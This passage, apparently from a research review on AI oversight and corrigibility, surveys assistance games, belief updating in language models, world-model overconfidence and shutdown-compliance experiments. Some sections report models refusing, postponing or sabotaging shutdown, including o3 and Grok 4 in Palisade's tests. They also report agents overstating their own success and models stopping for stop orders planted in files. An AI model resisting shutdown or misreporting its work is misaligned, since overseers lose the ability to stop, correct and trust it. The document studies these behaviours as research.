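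Larger games also have computational limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which an assistant sees only the human's actions. They give efficient learning methods for both players that, over time, approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would earn. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in general.

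### Learning to ask without learning what people want

An agent can also learn to defer without any belief about θ. In *The Oversight Game*, a fixed policy proposes each action, and a separate layer decides whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she chooses to oversee.

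The agent and the human receive the same reward. They lose a large amount for any unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. The designers decide in advance which actions are unsafe, so the agent has nothing to infer about the objective. In one experiment, an unsafe action reduces the reward by 50, and asking and overseeing reduce it by 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the harm, it increases the expected reward once the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

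That experiment used a small map with lava that the fixed policy had never learned to avoid. The human's corrections were random choices among safe moves. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end the agent asked in about 28% of steps. A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email or payment services. One language model acted as the agent and another played the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

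*The Oversight Game* proves that some safe pair of strategies needs the least oversight, and that neither player can reduce that oversight further by changing strategy alone without making the pair unsafe. But the game's rules also allow a bad stable outcome in which the human never oversees and the agent never asks. Either player would lose 0.1 by changing alone and would prevent nothing, so unsafe actions continue. Training avoided this outcome in both experiments, but an agent that kept learning alongside an inattentive human could learn to stop asking.

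This approach needs a list of unsafe actions during training, but not a record of what people wanted or a model that connects their actions to θ. If digging up treasured roses is on the list, the gardener can learn to ask first, and the owner can stop it. Otherwise, the gardener has no reason to ask. Even when the owner stops it, its fixed policy learns nothing about her roses and will propose the same job the next time it runs.

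## Do language models treat a stop request as information about the task?

An assistant built on a language model usually has only the text of the conversation, without a list of unsafe actions or a record of what its user wanted in the past. A stop request is part of that text. The model could use the request to revise its view of the task, or it could obey or ignore the request without revising anything. Most research on how models revise their beliefs about a user relies on simpler evidence than a stop request, such as which of three flights a traveller picks.

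### Learning from a user's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as booking assistants for simulated travellers. Each of the 624 possible travellers had fixed tastes in departure time, flight length, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the traveller chose. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights, where a random guess would be right a third of the time.

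They compared the models with a program that starts with every traveller equally likely and applies Bayes' rule exactly after each choice.

| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, explains that untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This may be why the original models did well from the start when 500 real people took the travellers' place, since most people do like cheap flights. But the models still didn't improve from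 round to round. They all date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, which means that they trained them further on example conversations. In one set of examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guesses wrong in the early rounds. Both sets were about flights only, but the researchers also tested the models on choosing hotels and on shopping for real products. These are the final-round results for Gemma 2 9B:

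| Training examples | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Always correct | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian program | 76% | 66% | 73% |

On all three tasks, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B learned more from copying a program's educated guesses than from copying the right answers. Some of the skill carried over to products whose possible attractions nobody could list in advance.

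If two flights differ only in price, a traveller's choice shows whether they care about price, but a choice between flights that differ in every respect is harder to interpret. The original Gemma model didn't respond to this difference in how much choices reveal. Both fine-tuned versions did, and the one trained on the Bayesian program responded more. A model would need the same sensitivity to learn more from a user who stops it after reading its plan than from one who stops it because her phone rang.

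### Holding a belief and using it

A model can also carry information about a user without acting on it. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for this inside the three versions of Gemma. The study first measured how often each version recommended the same flight as the Bayesian program. The version trained on the program agreed with it 84% of the time, the version trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time, and the original was close to chance.

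They then trained probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover a belief about the traveller's tastes from the middle layers onward in both fine-tuned versions, but more accurately in the one trained on the Bayesian program.

To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers changed them. They averaged the internal activity from conversations with one kind of traveller, such as those who strongly preferred low prices, and blended that average into the network during a different conversation. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian program's would. The version trained on the program scored 77% on this test, while the version trained on correct answers scored 52%, which is near chance. Blending in a random pattern of the same size barely changed any answers.

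Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs that the probes had recovered. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 69% to 78% for the version trained on correct answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the other. The first version therefore encoded information about the traveller that it did not use. If the same happened with a stop request, a model could encode that its user dislikes a job and still continue with it.

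These experiments cover only flights, and the model is told that each choice is feedback on its recommendation. A stop request is an instruction, so a model can follow it without inferring anything about what the user wants.

### What models do when someone tells them to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to stop requests. In each test, the researchers cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserted a stop request and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (developers' own sessions with coding agents). Combining these with seven models, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points gave 63,000 tests.

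In these tests, the model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It can also ask the test software to check the digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to keep working. Non-compliance was 0.8% on the bug fixes, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developer sessions.

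One of the six requests was a plain instruction to stop now, and another reported that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. The other four cited a failure in a live system, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, and a token budget (the amount of text the model may process) that was 95% used. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the model could not check the sender.

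| Request | Bug fixes, can check | Command line, can check | Developer sessions, can check | Bug fixes, cannot check | Command line, cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Managerial intervention | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Plain stop | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% |
| Production incident | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 18.3% |
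| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| Token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 31.1% |

Only the cancellation message directly addresses whether anyone still wants the work, because it says that the requesting team has cancelled the task and won't use the changes. When models could check the sender, non-compliance was lowest for this message in all three settings, as we would expect if they took it as information about the task. A spent budget doesn't make the work less valuable, and non-compliance on the bug fixes was highest for the budget warning.

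This is weak evidence, though. On the bug fixes and the developer sessions, the gap between cancellation and managerial intervention is well within the margin of error. The messages also differ in sender, tone and reason all at once. When models couldn't check the sender, they complied most often with managerial intervention, although that message includes nothing about the value of the task. Its authority may have mattered more, or models may have taken the word "emergency" to mean that the work was causing harm.

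Models sometimes took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". When models could check the sender, this reading accounted for only about seven of the 51 replies that didn't comply with the warning in the bug-fix tests. But when they couldn't check, Kimi failed to stop for the warning in 46% of those tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%.

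In some cases, how close the model was to finishing also mattered. On the bug fixes, DeepSeek failed to comply with 1.6% of requests near the start of a recording and 6.1% of those near the end. Across the models, replies to late requests more often mentioned that the task was nearly done. A model that took the request to mean the fix was unwanted would have no reason to finish it, however little work remained.

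### Checking who sent the request

A reply that neither stopped nor did any work counted as non-compliant in the tests where models couldn't check the sender, but not in the main tests. A fairer comparison is therefore the share of all replies that failed to register a stop, which the table gives for the command-line tasks. The table's last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Biyani and colleagues hid the managerial request in files or query results that the agent read while working. In that experiment, the right response was to carry on.

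| Model | No stop, can check | No stop, cannot check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the sender. DeepSeek was the exception, mostly because many of its replies in the main tests neither stopped nor continued the task. The three models that stopped most reliably for genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. A line in a spreadsheet is poor evidence of what the user wants, so these models may comply partly because they tend to stop for any text that looks like a stop order.

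Some models carried on even after the software confirmed the signature. In the developer sessions, about 61% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check. Some of these may reflect confusion about the options. In 18.5% of the classifiable non-compliant replies from those sessions, the model accepted the shutdown in words but chose the action for postponing it. The figure was 46% for the plain stop request, which helps explain its high rate in that column.

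In a clearer case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it had finished the fix but hadn't submitted it. That may even have been what the developer would have wanted. A scheduled shutdown is no reason to think the fix is unwelcome, so the model could believe both that the order was real and that the work was still worth submitting.

### The dispute over Palisade's experiments

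Earlier shutdown tests found much higher rates of resistance. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even when its instructions had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

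Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions explain much of this behavior. The user has asked for answers, and the shutdown prevents the model from submitting them, so the model has to guess which request takes priority. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions.

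| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown overrides everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths is finished | 100% |

A run counted as a failure if the model looked through its files before complying, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93%. With the two versions of the clarified instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Google DeepMind argues that behaviour this sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a drive to survive, though it doesn't present its own wording as a general solution.

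While Google DeepMind was preparing its reply, Palisade reported in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, where it also worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. Thorstad reviews Palisade's 2026 results, which cover thirteen models. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

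Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4. When told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad replies that the persistent problem is largely confined to one of the thirteen models. He also points out that Palisade studied a single task in which continuing harmed nobody.

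In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have seen shutdown as an obstacle. It may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but given the instruction more weight. A team member replied that this reasoning might apply only to the current task. A model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its maths may have no general tendency to preserve itself, and the experiment can't show whether it does. The reader thought the distinction mattered little because the same reasoning applies to a very wide range of tasks.

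In both explanations, the model treats the shutdown as something that interrupts the task. Palisade's warning gives the model no reason to think the user has stopped wanting the answers, so a model could correctly treat the shutdown like a scheduled power cut. The clarified instructions work by ranking shutdown above the maths, much as Benavoli and colleagues propose to do in the agent's preferences. The instructions don't change the value of the maths.

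### Why these tests cannot identify the reason

A model may stop because training taught it to obey stop orders, or because it has concluded that its user no longer wants the work. These tests can't distinguish the two. In *ShutdownMod*, the test ends as soon as the model stops, so no later behaviour can show whether the model still believes the user wants the work.

Refusal is just as hard to interpret. On the command-line tasks, 39% of non-compliant replies described the request as suspicious, as did 71% on the production incident. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. If a model treats a message as forged, its refusal doesn't show how it would interpret a genuine one.

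The reasons models give are also unreliable. On the bug fixes, 52% of non-compliant replies gave no reason. Explanations can depend on how someone asks for them. A reader's comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation into the motives behind model misbehaviour, discusses a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when shown the same record as an outsider.

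Models may also infer that they are being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it didn't comply immediately. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it raised this possibility in 89% of the remaining failures. Two other models rated the command-line transcripts from *ShutdownMod* as almost certainly tests, but rated the developer sessions about as realistic as genuine conversations from a separate collection.

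### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether a model learns from a stop request by varying how informative the request is and then giving the model a related task. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to stop while it is deleting old drafts from a project folder. Later, she asks it to tidy a second folder and doesn't mention drafts. The researchers would record whether it deletes the drafts there.

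Before the first job, the agent reads a log of 20 earlier jobs, ten that the user wanted and ten that she didn't. The log has three versions:

- She stopped nine of the unwanted jobs and one of the wanted ones.
- She stopped five of each.
- She stopped one of the unwanted jobs and nine of the wanted ones, because she likes to take over once a job is going well.

She stopped half of the jobs in every version, so a model that only forecasts how often she stops jobs would treat all three versions alike. But if the agent starts 50% sure that she wants the drafts gone, Bayes' rule puts that probability at 10% after a stop in the first version, 50% in the second and 90% in the third. The stop message should have the same wording and a confirmed signature each time, so that neither tone nor doubt about the sender can explain a difference between versions.

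| How the agent treats the stop | She stops mostly unwanted jobs | She stops jobs at random | She stops mostly wanted jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence about what she wants | Deletes fewer drafts | No change | Deletes more drafts |
| As an order about the first folder only | No change | No change | No change |
| As a reason for general caution | Deletes fewer drafts | Deletes fewer drafts | Deletes fewer drafts |

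The changes are relative to an agent that read the same log but received no stop request. An unrelated second task, such as summarising a report, would show whether a stop request makes the agent hesitant about everything. Researchers could also ask the agent in a separate run whether the user wants her drafts kept. If it answers correctly and deletes them anyway, it has the same weakness as the Gemma model trained on correct answers. If researchers can access the model's internal activity, they could look for the belief there and change it, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did.

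*Why Did My Model Do That?* supports this general approach. It found that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but it also warns that it can be hard to know what such a change alters. For example, a user who keeps stopping jobs she wants might seem erratic, and the agent might then disregard her instead of learning from her. Using several different logs and cover stories would reduce that risk. The second request should also not mention drafts, because *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that confounders such as conflicting instructions can produce misleading results.

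In the flight experiments, the original Gemma model ignored how informative a choice was, so a similar model might obey every stop request and behave the same way in all three versions. Researchers could then fine-tune it on the Bayesian program's flight recommendations and repeat the test. That training carried over from flights to shopping, so it might carry over to stop requests too.

A last variation would test whether the agent defers before any stop. In the second folder, the agent could delete the drafts at once, or announce the deletion and pause so the user could prevent it. If the gains and losses from deleting drafts are equal, the covariance condition favours pausing only in the first version. In the second version, the user's decision is unrelated to what she wants, and in the third, she would tend to stop the deletion when she wanted it and allow it when she didn't.

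## How do errors about consequences make an agent act without waiting?

An agent can correctly predict its user's objections and still be wrong to act without her, because the value of waiting also depends on what the agent expects its action to do. If it is sure that deleting a folder will do no harm, it has little reason to ask first. Sometimes that confidence is justified, and asking would only make the outcome worse.

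### When acting alone is right

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption in their File Deletion Game. A user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works on version 1.0 or modern code that works on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which type it has. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

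| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she says yes. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Under the best joint policy, which is worth 7/4, the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. If asked about legacy code, she would stop it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. The covariance between her decision and the value of the action is negative, so the assistant does better by running legacy code without asking her.

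If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could approve only the two combinations that work, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. If the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to wait.

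Between these extremes, a better-informed user can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If she can see the whole number, it should run type A at once and ask only about type B. The extra digit changes her answer on version 1.1 from no to yes, because code of unknown type is worth running on that version on average. Yes is the right answer for type B but the wrong one for type A, so the assistant stops asking about type A. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, which benefits both of them, but the user has less control.

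Letting the assistant send messages can also make it wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does, though they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so a policy that maximises it isn't always desirable.

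### The same decision, made in error

Garber and colleagues assume that the assistant reads the code correctly. Suppose instead that when it identifies code as legacy, there is a probability ε that the code is really modern. The user's answers stay the same as before. Modern code is worth (−5 + 5)/2 = 0 on average if the assistant runs it at once. If the assistant asks first, it is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, because she prevents the crash. The assistant's two options are therefore worth:

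- Run the code at once: (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 = 1 − ε
- Ask first: (1 − ε) × (−0.5) + ε × 2.5 = −0.5 + 3ε

Asking is better once the error rate ε exceeds 0.375. But an assistant that believes ε is zero will value running the code at 1 and asking at −0.5, whatever the true rate is. If the true rate is 0.5, running the code is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 1, and the assistant will crash the computer one time in four.

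The assistant does the same calculation, with the same confidence, whether its readings are perfect or no better than chance. To tell which, it would need other evidence, such as a record of how often its earlier readings were right.

### How overconfidence reduces the incentive to wait

An agent doesn't have to be completely certain to make this mistake. If the human is rational and the agent would otherwise act, the incentive to wait is the expected harm that she would prevent. For a bell-curve belief about U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that is:

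Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table uses a mean of 1 and a fixed loss of 0.01 for waiting, which might come from the delay.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to wait (Δ) | Best choice if waiting costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Wait |
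| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | Act |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | Act |

An agent that underestimates its standard deviation can greatly underestimate the incentive to wait, because harmful outcomes lie in the tail of the bell curve, and the tail shrinks much faster than the curve narrows. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the agent believes it is 0.25, it underestimates the incentive by a factor of more than 40,000 and skips a wait that would have been worth 0.073 after subtracting the cost of waiting.

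Overestimating the mean has a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 1, an agent that believes the mean is 2 when it is really 1 will estimate the incentive to wait at about 0.0085, which is also too low to outweigh the loss from waiting. A learned world model can contain both errors at once.

### Where false confidence comes from

The simplest source is a network that gives one prediction for each action and no estimate of its error. If the agent treats that prediction as certain, σ is zero and the agent gains nothing by waiting. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) notes that such networks tend to overfit when data is scarce, and that researchers therefore generally prefer Bayesian neural networks, which also estimate uncertainty. It distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge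 and would disappear with unlimited data. A model can represent aleatoric uncertainty without representing epistemic uncertainty. For example, it might learn from a few mild winters that 95% of replanted roses survive, but have no way to represent that its data include no hard frost.

World models can also make wrong predictions about situations that are rare in their training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain danger zone. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. Recordings that end when an owner stops her robot leave the same kind of gap in the training data.

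The model may also discard the information that would have revealed the danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can share the same latent, the short code into which a world model compresses its observations. Any safety check that uses only this code must treat the two situations alike. Among the designs the paper compared, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels mixed up the fewest cases. The resulting system refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

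Errors also build up over a long plan, since each prediction starts from the last one. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this in MuZero, the game-playing system whose model predicts only rewards, values and policies. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were highly accurate, but errors grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested, ten steps in the control tasks and five in Breakout, even for the agent's own usual behaviour.

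The model's errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues therefore tried letting the planner search freely, without the learned policy that normally steers it towards familiar actions. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, free search with the learned model failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked partly, but much less well than free search with the true rules. They conclude that the learned policy also limits the effect of model errors by keeping the search where the model is more accurate.

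Nobody supervises the agent in these games, but the result suggests a risk when an owner tries to shut an agent down. A plan to bypass the owner would usually be unfamiliar, so the model's estimate of its value would be especially unreliable. An agent that searches more widely for good plans is more likely to find such a plan whose value its model overestimates.

### Planners find their models' mistakes

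A planner picks whichever action looks best, so it tends to pick actions whose value its model has overestimated. Suppose a robot gardener compares ten ways of digging out a rose bush, each really worth −1 to the owner. The model's estimates have independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 0.5. With 100 plans to choose from, it will seem to be worth about 1.5, although a rational owner would stop every one of them.

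Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy using transitions that the model misestimates to get high returns that it would not get in the real environment. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), a policy trained inside a learned model to avoid danger can also exploit the model's errors about unfamiliar actions and overestimate how safe those actions are.

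*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is almost unavoidable in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. If an agent can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless its ranking of all policies matches their real ranking, or all policies have the same predicted value or the same real value. This is because a small change that raises a policy's predicted value but lowers its real value means the model has ranked the old and new versions wrongly. If no small change ever does this, the two rankings agree everywhere. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

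Small misrankings may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and a misranking is large if the model prefers a plan by more than 1 point when that plan is really worse by more than 1 point. If the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1%, large misrankings are impossible for an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, where the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). The same guarantee for 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.01%, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about 100 times more accurate. These are worst-case figures for environments with finitely many situations and actions, and a typical model may do much better.

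### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. For M models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f_m(s, a) is the situation that model m predicts after action a in situation s, and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction. The planner can subtract a penalty proportional to u from the reward. *WOMBET* (2026) proves that maximising this reduced reward maximises a lower bound on the true return. The proof assumes that the disagreement is always at least as large as the model's error, and an overconfident ensemble violates this assumption.

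Penalties of this kind can make plans more realistic. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a policy trained without a penalty earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain situations. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward but brought it closer to the reward in the simulator.

Seo and colleagues used disagreement in a safety filter, a program that replaces any proposed action that the world model predicts will lead to failure. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran the task from 1,000 starting positions with each filter.

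| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ignores the model's uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Avoids all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Avoids epistemic uncertainty only | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty prevented about a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter. Avoiding every kind of uncertainty prevented slightly more, but left the robot unable to finish over a quarter of the time. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still be wrong about situations that resemble its training data, where the ensemble's predictions can be expected to agree.

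In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's members had all learned the same normal speed, so their disagreement stayed low everywhere, including in the slippery zone, where their predictions were wrong. A filter based on that disagreement let the car hit an obstacle.

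Their own filter compares each prediction with what the car observes next. It considers a wider range of possible situations when recent errors are larger, and judges safety by the worst one. It detected the extra speed and steered the car away in time. This works when errors show up before the harm. A car slides for several steps before it hits something, but a gardener that cuts through the main root of a rose gets no earlier warning. The filter starts cautiously when it has little data, but errors in an earlier calibration set determine its maximum caution.

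An ensemble that works well one step ahead can still miss errors in longer predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model that Dreamer uses, on four simulated control tasks. When they started the model in an unfamiliar situation, its imagined future tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The ensemble's disagreement then fell, although the prediction was still far from what would really have happened. If the familiar situations had high rewards, the model also predicted too much reward. In models that work directly with joint positions and speeds, predictions instead became unstable and disagreement rose. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the drift as observations rather than definitive findings, because it comes partly from inspecting plots.

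A gardening robot trained mostly on successful jobs could make the same mistake. It might predict that a strange job will gradually turn into an ordinary one, and become more confident the further ahead it looks.

Even an accurate estimate of uncertainty about what happens next may be a poor guide to danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a room with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. With no penalty, the robot collided in 26% of runs. Wang then kept the model and planner the same and changed only what the planner avoided.

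| What the planner avoids | Collisions with a light penalty | Collisions with a heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 30% | 34% |
| Situations like those before past collisions | 16% | 14% |
| A short time until collision | 12% | 11% |
| Being close to an obstacle | 4% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement made the robot less safe. Disagreement was high where the robot couldn't tell what would happen next, and it correlated only weakly (below 0.15) with how close the robot was to an obstacle. The penalty therefore pushed the robot into predictable places, some of which were next to hazards. More accurate models didn't solve the problem. The robot collided in 12% of runs with one model, compared with 14% with a model that had twice the prediction error. Wang limits these conclusions to settings where the robot can't see everything and where harm rises sharply once it crosses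 a boundary. Uncertainty penalties work better in smoother environments that the robot can fully observe.

Agents built on language models can estimate their chances in words, but these estimates can also be badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents how likely it was that they had completed a task. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but its real success rate was 22%. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, Gemini would value an average task at 0.54 when it is really worth −0.56. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most accurate estimates. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, one agent wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state" without comparing its average return of about 17 with the baseline's 3,395. Both papers date from February 2026, so newer models may judge themselves better.

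### Why a penalty doesn't make an agent ask

In the robot experiments, there is no human to consult, so caution means choosing a different action. An agent with an off switch can also wait, but an uncertainty penalty does surprisingly little to encourage waiting.

Suppose the agent expects its action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.25, and its designers subtract 0.5 from that value because the world model is uncertain about it. Acting alone is now worth 0.5. If the agent waits, it expects the human to approve almost every time, and it then takes the same action with the same penalty. Waiting still gains it almost nothing, so it acts alone if waiting loses any noticeable value. If the penalty is well above 1, the agent abandons the job without asking the human.

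Designers could instead make the agent more uncertain about U, which gives it more to gain from waiting. They could also remove the penalty once the human approves. Either change makes sense only if she has information about the danger that the model lacks.

### Which uncertainty can a human resolve?

A human's decision can help only with what she knows better than the agent does. A rose bush owner who hasn't seen the forecast, for example, can't settle the risk of frost. Suppose that moving the bush has an average value of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the robot estimates both correctly. Suppose also that 94% of the variance comes from the frost and the rest from her tastes, which have a standard deviation of 0.25. Only her tastes affect her decision, so if the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the incentive to wait is again 0.000002. The robot has almost no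 reason to ask her, even though it isn't overconfident. It would do better to check the forecast or postpone the job.

Sometimes the agent knows about a danger that the human can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall, which makes the action worth −840 on average. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. If the shelf is sound, the action is worth 430, so she values it at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34%.

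In Tong's game, the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If it expects her to approve, it gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead and the stack falls. If both of them understand a request to mean that the robot has found a hazard, it asks, she stops the action, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. Without such an agreement, she might learn over several rounds, from the accidents she sees or from noticing when the robot asks.

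A shared signal helps only if the robot has detected the danger. If it has misread its sensors and classed the bracket as sound, it will send no warning, and only someone who can see the shelf directly can prevent the accident.

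## What does an agent conclude when the human objects and its model sees nothing wrong?

Suppose a colleague standing beside the warehouse shelf sees the broken bracket and tells the robot to stop. The robot's sensors show a sound shelf, and its world model predicts a safe lift. The robot can explain her command in three ways:

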